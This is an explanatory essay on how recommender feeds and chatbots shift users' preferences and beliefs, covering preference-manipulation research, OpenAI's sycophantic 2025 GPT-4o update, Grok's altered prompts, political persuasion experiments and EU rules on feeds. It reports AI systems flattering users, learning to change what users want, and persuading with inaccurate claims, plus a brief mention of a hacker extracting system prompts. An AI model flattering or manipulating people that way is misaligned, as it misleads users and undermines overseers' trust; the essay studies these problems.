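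It would be hard to show that a real feed had changed what a user wants. Suppose a platform promotes cooking videos for a month, and a user keeps watching them afterwards. She may have acquired a taste for cooking, or she may have liked it all along and the system had rarely shown her any cooking videos. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes the second possibility, in which a temporary campaign produces new data and the system learns from it about tastes it had missed. She clicks more in both cases, so a researcher can't tell them apart from the clicks alone. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

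### Short horizons and ordinary persuasion

Defenders of feeds can reply that many ranking systems predict only a user's reactions to the next few posts, as the formulas at Facebook and Twitter did. A system that optimizes over only one or two steps would never learn the ten-step strategy.

This is a good reason not to read the simulations as descriptions of today's feeds, but it is only a partial defence. Next-click systems also changed what simulated users wanted, and some harms come from short horizons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait. A misleading headline wins a click but makes the user trust the feed less afterwards. A next-click system keeps choosing such headlines, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid them. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring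 longer horizons.

Not all companies keep to short time horizons. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that Facebook had begun to integrate reinforcement learning into its systems. A company that tests several versions of a next-click system for months and keeps whichever brings the most users back may be doing by hand what the selection in Krueger's experiment did automatically.

Users can also counter a feed's influence themselves. In the mathematical model of *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a person who gradually uses a feed less drifts back to her original opinion. This requires no redesign, but she ends up leaving the platform.

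A broader reply is that all media change people's tastes. So do advertising, political campaigns, therapy and education, as Carroll and colleagues point out. Krueger and colleagues don't want to stop good arguments or evidence from changing people's minds. The numbers in the worked example would stay the same if "outraged posts" were replaced with "jazz". A listener who finds the first record difficult and loves the fifth has learned to appreciate jazz, and she may well be grateful for it.

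The reply is right that influence alone is no objection, but its comparison of a feed to a newspaper is less convincing. An editor prints the same front page for everybody, knows roughly what she wants readers to care about, and has to defend her choices to people who can all see them. A recommender can develop one strategy for left-wing users and the opposite one for right-wing users without anyone at the company knowing that either exists.

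### Which preferences count?

The jazz example also shows why better mathematics won't settle the matter. Under the purpose claim, a system that serves its user presumably takes its purpose from her preferences. If it can change those preferences, someone has to decide which ones it should serve.

Carroll and colleagues imagine a man called Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. Showing him the first one costs the system 100 points, but it turns him into a believer, and each one after that earns 100. The system breaks even at the second step and gains from the third. Bob as he was would want it never to show him such things. Bob as he has become wants it always to. The researchers compared eight rules for choosing between such verdicts and found a serious weakness in each:

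| Preferences that count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Those the user has at each moment | It can pay to change them |
| Those she ends up with | Any influence is acceptable if it leaves her satisfied |
| Those she began with | The system may hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| Those she would have had without the system | The system can't help her improve on them |
| Those she has at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter their course | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
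| Those she has at the next step only | Clickbait still pays |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it |
| All those she might come to have, each of which must prefer the system to its absence | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Deferring to the user's original preferences can justify a great deal of pressure, even though it may look cautious. In an example the researchers adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that deferred to his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there while he was miserable.

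Following users' current preferences is also difficult, because those can conflict with their earlier ones. Another of the paper's characters, Alice, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. The assistant must either fail to give her the protection she asked for or overrule an adult about her own dinner. It hasn't manipulated anyone, so this difficulty would remain even if engineers could remove every incentive for a system to change its users.

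People manage such conflicts without a theory, and Carroll and colleagues hope that AI systems can reach similarly acceptable compromises. One approach is to look at how a preference changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. For instance, a developer might give more weight to choices a person made after considering all the information. This could distinguish the jazz listener from Bob, if she knew what the system was doing and he did not. But it would require information about why a person's preferences had changed, which a record of clicks doesn't contain.

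*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports that methods for aligning AI with human values still tend to treat preferences as fixed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a way to limit a system's influence on preferences without first deciding which preferences are best. The method compares the preferences a person would be expected to have under a given system with those she would have under a baseline, then caps the total difference over a period and the size of any single step. Someone still has to choose the baseline and the caps, and if the company running the system chooses them, it decides how far it may change its own users' preferences.

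For example, a simplified cap might prevent the feed in the worked example from raising the user's click probability for outrage by more than 0.2 in total. The feed could then show her at most two outraged posts, which would earn 0.9 expected clicks, while two calm posts would earn 1.0, so it would gain nothing by showing them. The same cap would also stop the feed from introducing her to jazz.

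## Who decides what a chatbot says, and how far does it change beliefs?

A company that wanted to cap a chatbot's influence on its users would have to do so indirectly, because it could not just write the cap into the program. It would rely on the same tools it uses to shape everything else the chatbot writes: the training data, the ratings used to reward responses in training, the company's written rules and the system prompt.

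### Four ways to direct a chatbot

The company chooses the text a language model first learns from and can leave some sources out, but this is an imprecise way to control the model's opinions. Adding a few hundred pages on drug safety won't reliably make a chatbot careful about medicine, and nobody at the company can say which pages led to a particular answer.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage. Staff train the model to imitate good answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which several "reward signals" rate each of the model's answers. These signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI says choosing the signals is difficult because "each one has its quirks".

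Ratings give a company control over a chatbot's general habits but not over each sentence it writes. If raters prefer sympathetic replies to grieving people, the model may also become more sympathetic to a man who wants to send his boss an abusive letter, a case the raters never considered.

A company's written rules are the clearest statement of what it wants from its chatbot. OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec, so outsiders can read and argue about them. But the rules affect the chatbot only through the examples, ratings and tests that staff base on them, and a rule that nobody tests may have little effect.

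The system prompt is the quickest of the four to change. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the non-profit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that a new prompt can alter a chatbot's behaviour without a full update. The company also knows the prompt's exact wording, but how the model interprets it depends on the model's training. For example, an instruction to be frank might make one model concise and another rude.

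### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

This was an extreme case of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to sacrifice accuracy to agree with or flatter its user. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* links sycophancy to the pursuit of human approval, which also made the chatbots in the simulations go wrong.

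OpenAI had combined several changes, including fresher data, a change in how the chatbot used its memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a man asks whether he should put all his savings into a restaurant. The main signal and the user-feedback signal each rate two possible answers from 0 to 1, and training rewards a weighted average of the ratings:

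| Answer | Main signal | User feedback | Average if feedback counts for 10% | Average if feedback counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The candid answer scores higher until feedback counts for more than about 29 per cent of the total, when the flattering answer overtakes it. Each signal's ratings stay the same and only the balance between the signals changes, so a team that checked each signal separately would find nothing wrong.

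The finished model scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests required before release measured it. Managers gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

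The user trial was particularly unlikely to catch that the model pleased people too much. OpenAI judges such trials partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had just trained the model to get better ratings.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it", and noted that OpenAI's Model Spec has a section against sycophancy. "Goals" may be too strong a word for a habit that training had reinforced, but he was right about the mismatch, because OpenAI had trained a model that broke a rule the company wrote to protect the purpose it had chosen.

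OpenAI corrected the mistake much faster than Facebook corrected its 2018 ranking. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday it knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. This is weak evidence that the prompt was to blame, because OpenAI's Sunday edit came in between.

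OpenAI had two advantages over Facebook. It still had the old model, and no publishers or political parties had reorganised around the new one. The fault was also easier to notice than a post missing from a feed, because anyone who got an absurdly flattering reply could see the problem and complain. If the update had made ChatGPT only slightly more agreeable, OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice.

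OpenAI now tests for sycophancy before a release and says it will block a launch over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good. It also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could reduce flattery that people soon tire of. But in the simulated feeds, optimizing over long horizons rewarded the system for changing users, so OpenAI would also need to check how its chatbot was keeping them satisfied.

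### Grok's instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that replies to people publicly on X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering innocuous questions with information about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to a statement quoted by Gizmodo, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3.15 that morning that directed the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic.

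Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the modification had got around xAI's review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. This time the company promised stricter checks on employees and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, it also said it would publish its system prompts so that the public could "give feedback to every prompt change".

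In early July xAI rewrote the instructions. They now told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Soon afterwards Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, as Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

xAI gave a different cause. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, it said that a code update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. These led Grok to copy the tone of the posts it was replying to, even extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI took the chatbot offline and removed the old code.

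xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying model, The Decoder reports. That can be only part of the explanation. The instructions that these reports quote mention neither Jews nor Hitler, so the model must have supplied them from its training or from posts on X. Czopek thinks both probably played a role.

xAI's promise to publish its prompts also proved less useful than it seemed. One of the sentences that xAI blamed described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison could not find this sentence in the history of prompts that xAI had published. If old code had restored it by accident, nobody would have thought to publish it. But outside reviewers would be most useful when the company itself doesn't know what its chatbot has been told.

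This rests largely on xAI's own account. If it is accurate, somebody in May wanted Grok to take a political line and went too far, since Grok repeated it to people who had asked about other things. By the same account, nobody wanted what Grok wrote in July. Both times, a few sentences of instructions changed what Grok told everyone within hours. Humans caused both incidents, as an instrumentalist can say, but the person who rewrote the prompt in May was controlling Grok against the stated policy of the company that owned it.

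Clumsy changes to a chatbot are easier to catch than subtle ones. If the person who changed Grok's instructions in May had told it to lean slightly to one side whenever somebody raised South African politics, few users would have noticed. How much this would matter depends on how far a chatbot can change people's opinions.

### What makes a political chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which later appeared in *Science*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models, and rated their agreement again. The researchers had told the model which side to take. They compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

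The instructions mattered a good deal. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while models told to offer plenty of facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some techniques that psychologists recommend, including moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values), did worse than the basic instruction. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average. This is reassuring for people who fear that chatbots will persuade users by exploiting personal information, at least for the kinds of information the researchers tried.

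Training also made chatbots more persuasive. The researchers built a second model to predict how much a reply would change somebody's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released in August 2024. So even if every large company barred its chatbot from campaigning, a political group could train its own from a free model.

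Chatbots that made more factual claims were more persuasive, by an average of 0.3 points per extra claim. But the chatbots that made the most claims were also less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to give facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points. About 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

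The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. The errors look like a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly. They are still a problem for the outcome claim, because the researchers had asked for high-quality facts as well as persuasion. A campaign manager who watched only the opinion scores would not see that some of the facts were wrong.

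### Conversations with voters

The same pattern appeared in an election study by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025. About two months before the 2024 American presidential election, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for the promoted candidate by around 2 to 3 points out of 100. The effect was larger on people who initially supported the other candidate. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (AIhub, 2026).

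The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where the chatbots moved voters about 10 points toward a candidate they had opposed. The shift was more than 10 points in Massachusetts, where the chatbots discussed a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. Voters had probably thought less about psychedelics than about Trump, so their opinions were less settled.

Vargiu and Nai compare these shifts with those from political advertising, which realistically changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is useful but needs care, because these shifts are in support measured on a scale, while the advertising figure is in votes. A voter who moves from 20 to 23 on a scale of support for Harris will almost certainly still vote for Trump. A 3-point shift in average support could therefore change far fewer than 3 per cent of votes.

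Lin's team had told the chatbots to stick to the facts. Most of their claims were accurate, but in every country and with every model, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones. Nobody had asked for this difference, which Vargiu and Nai suggest comes from imbalances in the information the models absorbed from their training data.

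### Chatbots against professional persuaders

Advertisements are a weak comparison for chatbots because they can't reply. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders. Its four experiments included 6,923 listeners, who typed messages to either a chatbot or a person without being told which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

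The human persuaders were debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later tried again after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in listeners' views (points) | AI's lead (points) |
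|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers found no individual human persuader who reliably beat the AI, so these averages do not appear to hide a few exceptional people. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a person.

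In the last experiment, the canvassers had an advantage because their firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They had to persuade each listener to give that charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The AI had an advantage because it could write more in less time. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced nearly 300 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, the number of factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

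So the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. A company or regulator might partly reduce that advantage by limiting the length of a chatbot's political messages, but this would also make the chatbot less useful to people who want a full explanation. Relying on listeners to notice errors looks less promising, because those who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up.

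### Influence that nobody ordered

In all of these experiments, a person told the chatbot which way to push people's beliefs, and it pushed that way. This is good evidence for the purpose claim and for much of the outcome claim. A party that uses such a chatbot to win votes has a tool that largely works, though voters may have reason to complain. The companies that supply the best chatbots would also have some power over both sides in an election, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

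The sycophantic GPT-4o is different, because nobody at OpenAI wanted it to encourage people's impulses. The 2025 experiments may contain a less obvious example. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two were equal in scale and differed only in their later training. They would expect a smaller gain from a hundred times more computing power. The share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower in the newer version. OpenAI presumably did not retrain the model to persuade people about British politics, so both changes were probably side effects of a general update.

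People also discuss politics with chatbots that nobody has told to persuade them. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research suggesting that such conversations can shift political views. This influence is harder to study than a campaign because the researcher hasn't told the chatbot what to argue for, such as higher taxes, and so doesn't know which opinion to measure or which way to expect it to move.

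A study that measures only the average change in opinion can miss the effect of a sycophantic chatbot. Suppose half of a chatbot's users favour a policy and half oppose it. The chatbot agrees with everyone, and each user's view becomes 3 points stronger. The average opinion stays the same, but the two groups are now 6 points further apart.

An order also leaves evidence. If investigators can get hold of a system prompt that favours a candidate, they can read it and ask who wrote it. Nobody orders a lean that arises from training data or users' ratings, so the company may sincerely deny intending it and still be the only party able to measure or remove it.

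### How much of this would survive outside a survey?

The participants in these studies had agreed to take part, and those in Hackenburg's experiments were paid. In Lin's study they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Outside a study, voters can leave a political conversation with a chatbot at any time, and most never start one. The 2025 participants could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid, but they stayed for seven on average, so they seem to have found the conversations interesting. That is weak evidence about people who would not join a political survey.

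The number of voters a campaign can reach may therefore limit its effect more than its skill at persuasion does. The 2026 conversations with an AI moved people by about 13 points, but they typically took around 14 minutes. If a party could get one voter in twenty to have such a conversation, the average shift across the electorate would be 0.05 × 13, or about 0.65 points. The other party would probably do the same, and the two effects would partly cancel out.

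The effects also fade:

| Study | Time of follow-up | Share of the original effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, as reported by Vargiu and Nai | 1 month | about a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

In the last of these, the researchers contacted the listeners again in September 2026. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared. An effect of 1.9 points is still surprisingly durable for a single conversation months earlier. But a campaign would do best to have its conversations in the last week before an election, when opponents have the least time to reply. These studies also didn't measure what happens to somebody who talks to the same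 chatbot every day for a year. The influence might build up, or the person might learn to discount it.

Some evidence suggests that people discount a chatbot they distrust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which chatbots tried to correct misconceptions. When researchers led people to see the chatbot as biased, they found it less persuasive, by about 0.3 standard deviations in the group that got the stronger treatment. They also became less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. This distrust protects people from a chatbot that openly takes sides, but it would also make them resist one that was correcting a real mistake.

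*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but found no evidence that tailoring the message or holding a conversation worked better than a single generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found conversation 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word text. Their result deserves more weight because they had a very large sample and found the same thing with two different models. Still, most of a chatbot's effect seems to come from presenting a decent argument, which a leaflet can also do.

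A chatbot's persuasive power can also do good. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that talking to an AI increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. Much of what politicians and campaigners tell voters is selective or misleading, so a reasonably accurate chatbot could leave many people better informed. But in 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

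## Can users steer what they are shown?

A feed or chatbot can develop behavior that nobody intended, and the company may take months to notice. Users sometimes notice first, for example when they get a fourth diet video in a row. Platforms offer them several ways to object. If these work, users share control of the feed with the company and help set its purpose.

### What each control does

The usual controls act on different steps of the ranking process, from gathering candidate posts to sorting them by score:

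| Control | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|
| "Not interested" or "see less" | Gives the model a negative signal, so it may lower its predictions for similar posts |
| Muting a word or an account | Removes matching posts, whatever their score |
| Following and unfollowing | Changes which posts become candidates |
| Chronological feed | Sorts posts by time instead of by score |
| Switching off personalisation | Stops the system using her past behaviour, so it has to rely on things like general popularity |
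| Resetting the feed | Discards what the system has learned about her, after which it starts learning again |
| Instructions in ordinary language | A language model works out which posts match her request, and the system raises or lowers them |
| Third-party feed | Replaces the company's ranking with somebody else's |

Muting and following work like written rules. If a user mutes the word "keto", posts containing it disappear, and she can predict this without knowing anything about the model. But a video that promotes the diet without naming it will still get through. The "not interested" button gives the system only a hint. A user who presses it may want no more diet videos, but the system receives only a negative response to one video, and the model has to infer whether she disliked the subject, the presenter or the song.

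Users normally can't change how much weight a system gives to a press of the "not interested" button. Suppose a system scores each topic by adding 1 when a user watches a video to the end and subtracting 3 when she presses the button. If she watches 20 diet videos to the end and presses the button on five of them, the topic's score is 20 − 15 = +5, so she will get more diet videos.

### Do the buttons work?

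The best-known test is Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 study of YouTube by the foundation behind the Firefox browser. It used data from 22,722 volunteers, and 2,757 people answered a survey. Mozilla estimated what share of unwanted recommendations each control prevented:

| Control on YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
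| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Blocking a channel, the control most like a written rule, was the most effective. More than half of the unwanted recommendations still arrived, perhaps because blocking one channel does nothing about similar videos from others. One participant complained of having to "routinely" prune things away.

YouTube replied that its controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers, according to 9to5Google. By its own account, then, the company decides how much a viewer's objection changes what they are shown. Echo chambers are a reasonable worry about politics, but a weak reason to keep showing injuries to someone who finds them upsetting.

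More recent evidence from TikTok is better for the buttons. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran the mobile app on simulated phones, with software doing the scrolling. They also found a way to copy one account's viewing history to another, so they could treat accounts with identical pasts differently. For each of three topics (cooking, fitness and sports betting), the experiment went as follows:

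1. An account searched for the topic and watched 25 videos. It then scrolled through 200 recommended videos, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest.
2. Copies of the account scrolled through 200 more. Some skipped videos on the topic, while others watched them and marked each one "not interested".
3. For a last 200 videos, half of the copies went back to watching the topic and the other half continued to reject it.

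TikTok's recommendations adapted quickly. In the first stage, sports betting made up 44.5 per cent of the feed for the account that showed interest in it, compared with 1.5 per cent for an account that skipped everything.

The feed also changed when accounts objected to a topic. In a preliminary test, cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 per cent for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75 per cent for accounts that pressed the button. The last figure took only about ten presses per account to reach and was statistically indistinguishable from the share shown to an account with no known interests. In the 15 full runs, pressing the button reduced the topic's share more than skipping did in ten and about as much in five.

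The accounts pressed the button much more consistently than people do, since they pressed it on every video they recognised as on the topic. People also have to find the button. Kaplan and colleagues point out that TikTok puts it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video, and that some users may not know it exists.

When accounts that had been skipping a topic started watching it again, TikTok brought it back in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs. Such relapses were less common after accounts had used "not interested". Kaplan and colleagues treat them as a limit on users' control, but TikTok could fairly answer that it was responding to a change in behaviour. That response would please someone who has taken up cooking again but not someone who is trying to stop gambling, and viewing time alone doesn't distinguish a new interest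 from a lapse.

Users can also push a feed towards particular content. *AutoLike* (2025) describes software that pressed "like" on selected TikTok videos and could steer the feed towards a chosen topic or mood, including sadness. So users have some control over what TikTok shows them, but they have to keep exercising it, and they can do so without meaning to.

### Typing what you want

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tried to reduce this effort. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts lets people type what they want to see more of or avoid, such as "scientific fun facts" or "video games", and adds or removes videos accordingly. To change the underlying recommendations too, it has to fake users' behaviour by sending YouTube simulated signals of interest.

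In a ten-day trial, all fifteen participants could type preferences and have their feed adjusted. Only some got the full version, which also asked questions as they scrolled and adjusted the feed automatically. The others had to remember to do everything themselves.

| | Full version | Users did it themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of times a person refined her preferences | 11.50 | 0.14 |
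| Share of the feed that users wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on such videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

Because both groups could use ordinary language, the difference must come from the prompts and the automation. This is discouraging for platforms that plan to add only a text box. But the trial was very small, and people who join a study about controlling their feeds may be unusually willing to answer questions from a feed.

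People do use controls in some cases. In a 53-day trial of a recommender that users could adjust, *Beyond Centralization* (2026) counted 248 settings changes and at least 79 uses of "don't recommend". Participants clicked on more of the standard personalised recommendations than of those from a mode designed to add variety. So giving people control does not necessarily lead them away from personalised feeds.

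### Feeds built by outsiders

A more radical option is to let users choose who does the ranking. Middleware is software from an outside provider that selects or filters what a platform's users see. The social network Bluesky already works partly this way. Anyone with the skill can run a custom feed on their own server. When a user opens the feed, the app fetches a list of posts from that server and displays them in the order it receives them. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) explains that researchers can use this openness to replace Bluesky's whole recommendation or moderation system in an experiment, without the company's cooperation.

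Barua and colleagues report that only a small fraction of users on platforms with custom feeds ever build one. The others can still pick a feed that somebody else has built, so this matters less than it seems to. A birdwatcher who does so hasn't designed her feed, but she can switch to another without losing her contacts or posts. On most platforms, a user who dislikes the ranking can fully escape it only by leaving the platform.

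Middleware would be harder to introduce on Facebook, where many posts are visible only to friends, and the people who wrote them may not want an unknown company to read them. Ranking posts for millions of people also costs money. If the outside provider earned that money from advertising, it would have the same reason as Facebook to maximize viewing time.

### Hardly anyone changes the settings

A European Commission official said only 0.2 per cent of TikTok's users choose the non-personalised feed, according to Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), which relays a Politico report. The official was anonymous, so the exact figure needs some caution.

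By contrast, about a quarter of the participants in the 2023 experiment on X were already using its chronological feed. X shows its two feeds as neighbouring tabs, which probably makes the chronological one easier to find. That feed is also a better product for many people, because it consists of posts from accounts they chose. A TikTok feed that can't use someone's history has much less information about what they like. The 0.2 per cent figure may therefore be low both because few people know about the alternative and because few like it.

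Companies can steer what people are shown more easily than users can. On the video platform studied in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, the average user received about 400 videos a day, and a campaign changed at most one of them. Total use rose by about 2 per cent during the campaign week, and night-time use by nearly 15 per cent. A viewer would probably not notice a change that small, let alone find a setting to reverse it.

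### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users some rights over recommender systems:

- **Article 27** requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria they use to recommend content, why these criteria matter, and how users can change them. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control that they can reach directly and easily.
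- **Article 38** requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option for each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Profiling here means using personal data to assess or predict things like someone's interests and behaviour.

Neither article gives users a say in the weights. Article 38 also doesn't require the option without profiling to be the default, or to be any good. A company could therefore offer an alternative that almost nobody would want and claim to have complied. But Article 25 of the Act forbids manipulative interface design, and a Dutch court has considered how easy the alternative must be to find and keep.

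### Bits of Freedom against Meta

In September 2025, the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom took Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to court. Both apps already had chronological feeds, but Bits of Freedom (2025) complained that Meta hid them behind a logo and that people who chose them lost direct access to features such as private messages. The apps also went back to the feed based on profiling whenever someone reopened them.

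On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Bits of Freedom and gave Meta two weeks to make a feed without profiling easy to reach and to keep a user's choice in place until the user changed it. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) explains that the court found it implausible that a user who had actively chosen such a feed would change her mind merely by moving to another part of the app. The court reasoned that making her choose again each time leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes her autonomy. It dismissed the remaining claims. According to PYMNTS, Bits of Freedom had also wanted Meta to publish how much each ranking criterion counts.

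Meta argued that it needed six to twelve months to make the changes, and that any order should lapse after the Dutch election on 29 October. If the court had accepted both arguments, the order would have lapsed before Meta had to comply. The appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year, so voters did not get the new settings before the election that had made the case urgent. Meta introduced them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, though roughly 4 per cent of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

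By the time the appeal was heard, Meta had stopped contesting the finding that it had broken the law, though it still disagrees and plans to argue the point in a full trial, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026). On 10 March the judges upheld the orders and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The daily penalty stayed at €100,000, so Meta would reach the new maximum after 100 days of disobedience instead of 50.

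The judges did not rule on whether Meta may remove useful features from the alternative feed, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to that complaint. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which can review how the lower courts applied the law but not their findings of fact. For now, Dutch users are the only Europeans who have won a right to the new settings.

### From better settings to different defaults

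The Commission has gone further and questioned features that affect people who never open a settings menu. So far it has issued only preliminary findings, which are formal accusations that a company can answer before any penalty.

In February 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of addictive design. It said that infinite scrolling, which keeps adding videos to the feed, could put people into "autopilot mode", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission made a similar accusation against Meta and demanded that Facebook and Instagram dismantle the features at issue, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). By September neither company had offered enough to settle its case, and a spokesperson said there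 was "nothing satisfactory on the table" (Eunews, 2026).

On 6 November the Commission provisionally found that the ranking of TikTok's main feed draws people into "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission thinks the "not interested" button may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit choices. The same problem appears in the worked example, where 20 views outweighed five objections.

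The experiment by Kaplan and colleagues only partly fits this finding. In it, the button worked well for accounts that used it relentlessly, even though they watched each video before rejecting it. The Commission's complaint is stronger if it is about ordinary users, who press the button occasionally and watch a lot in between.

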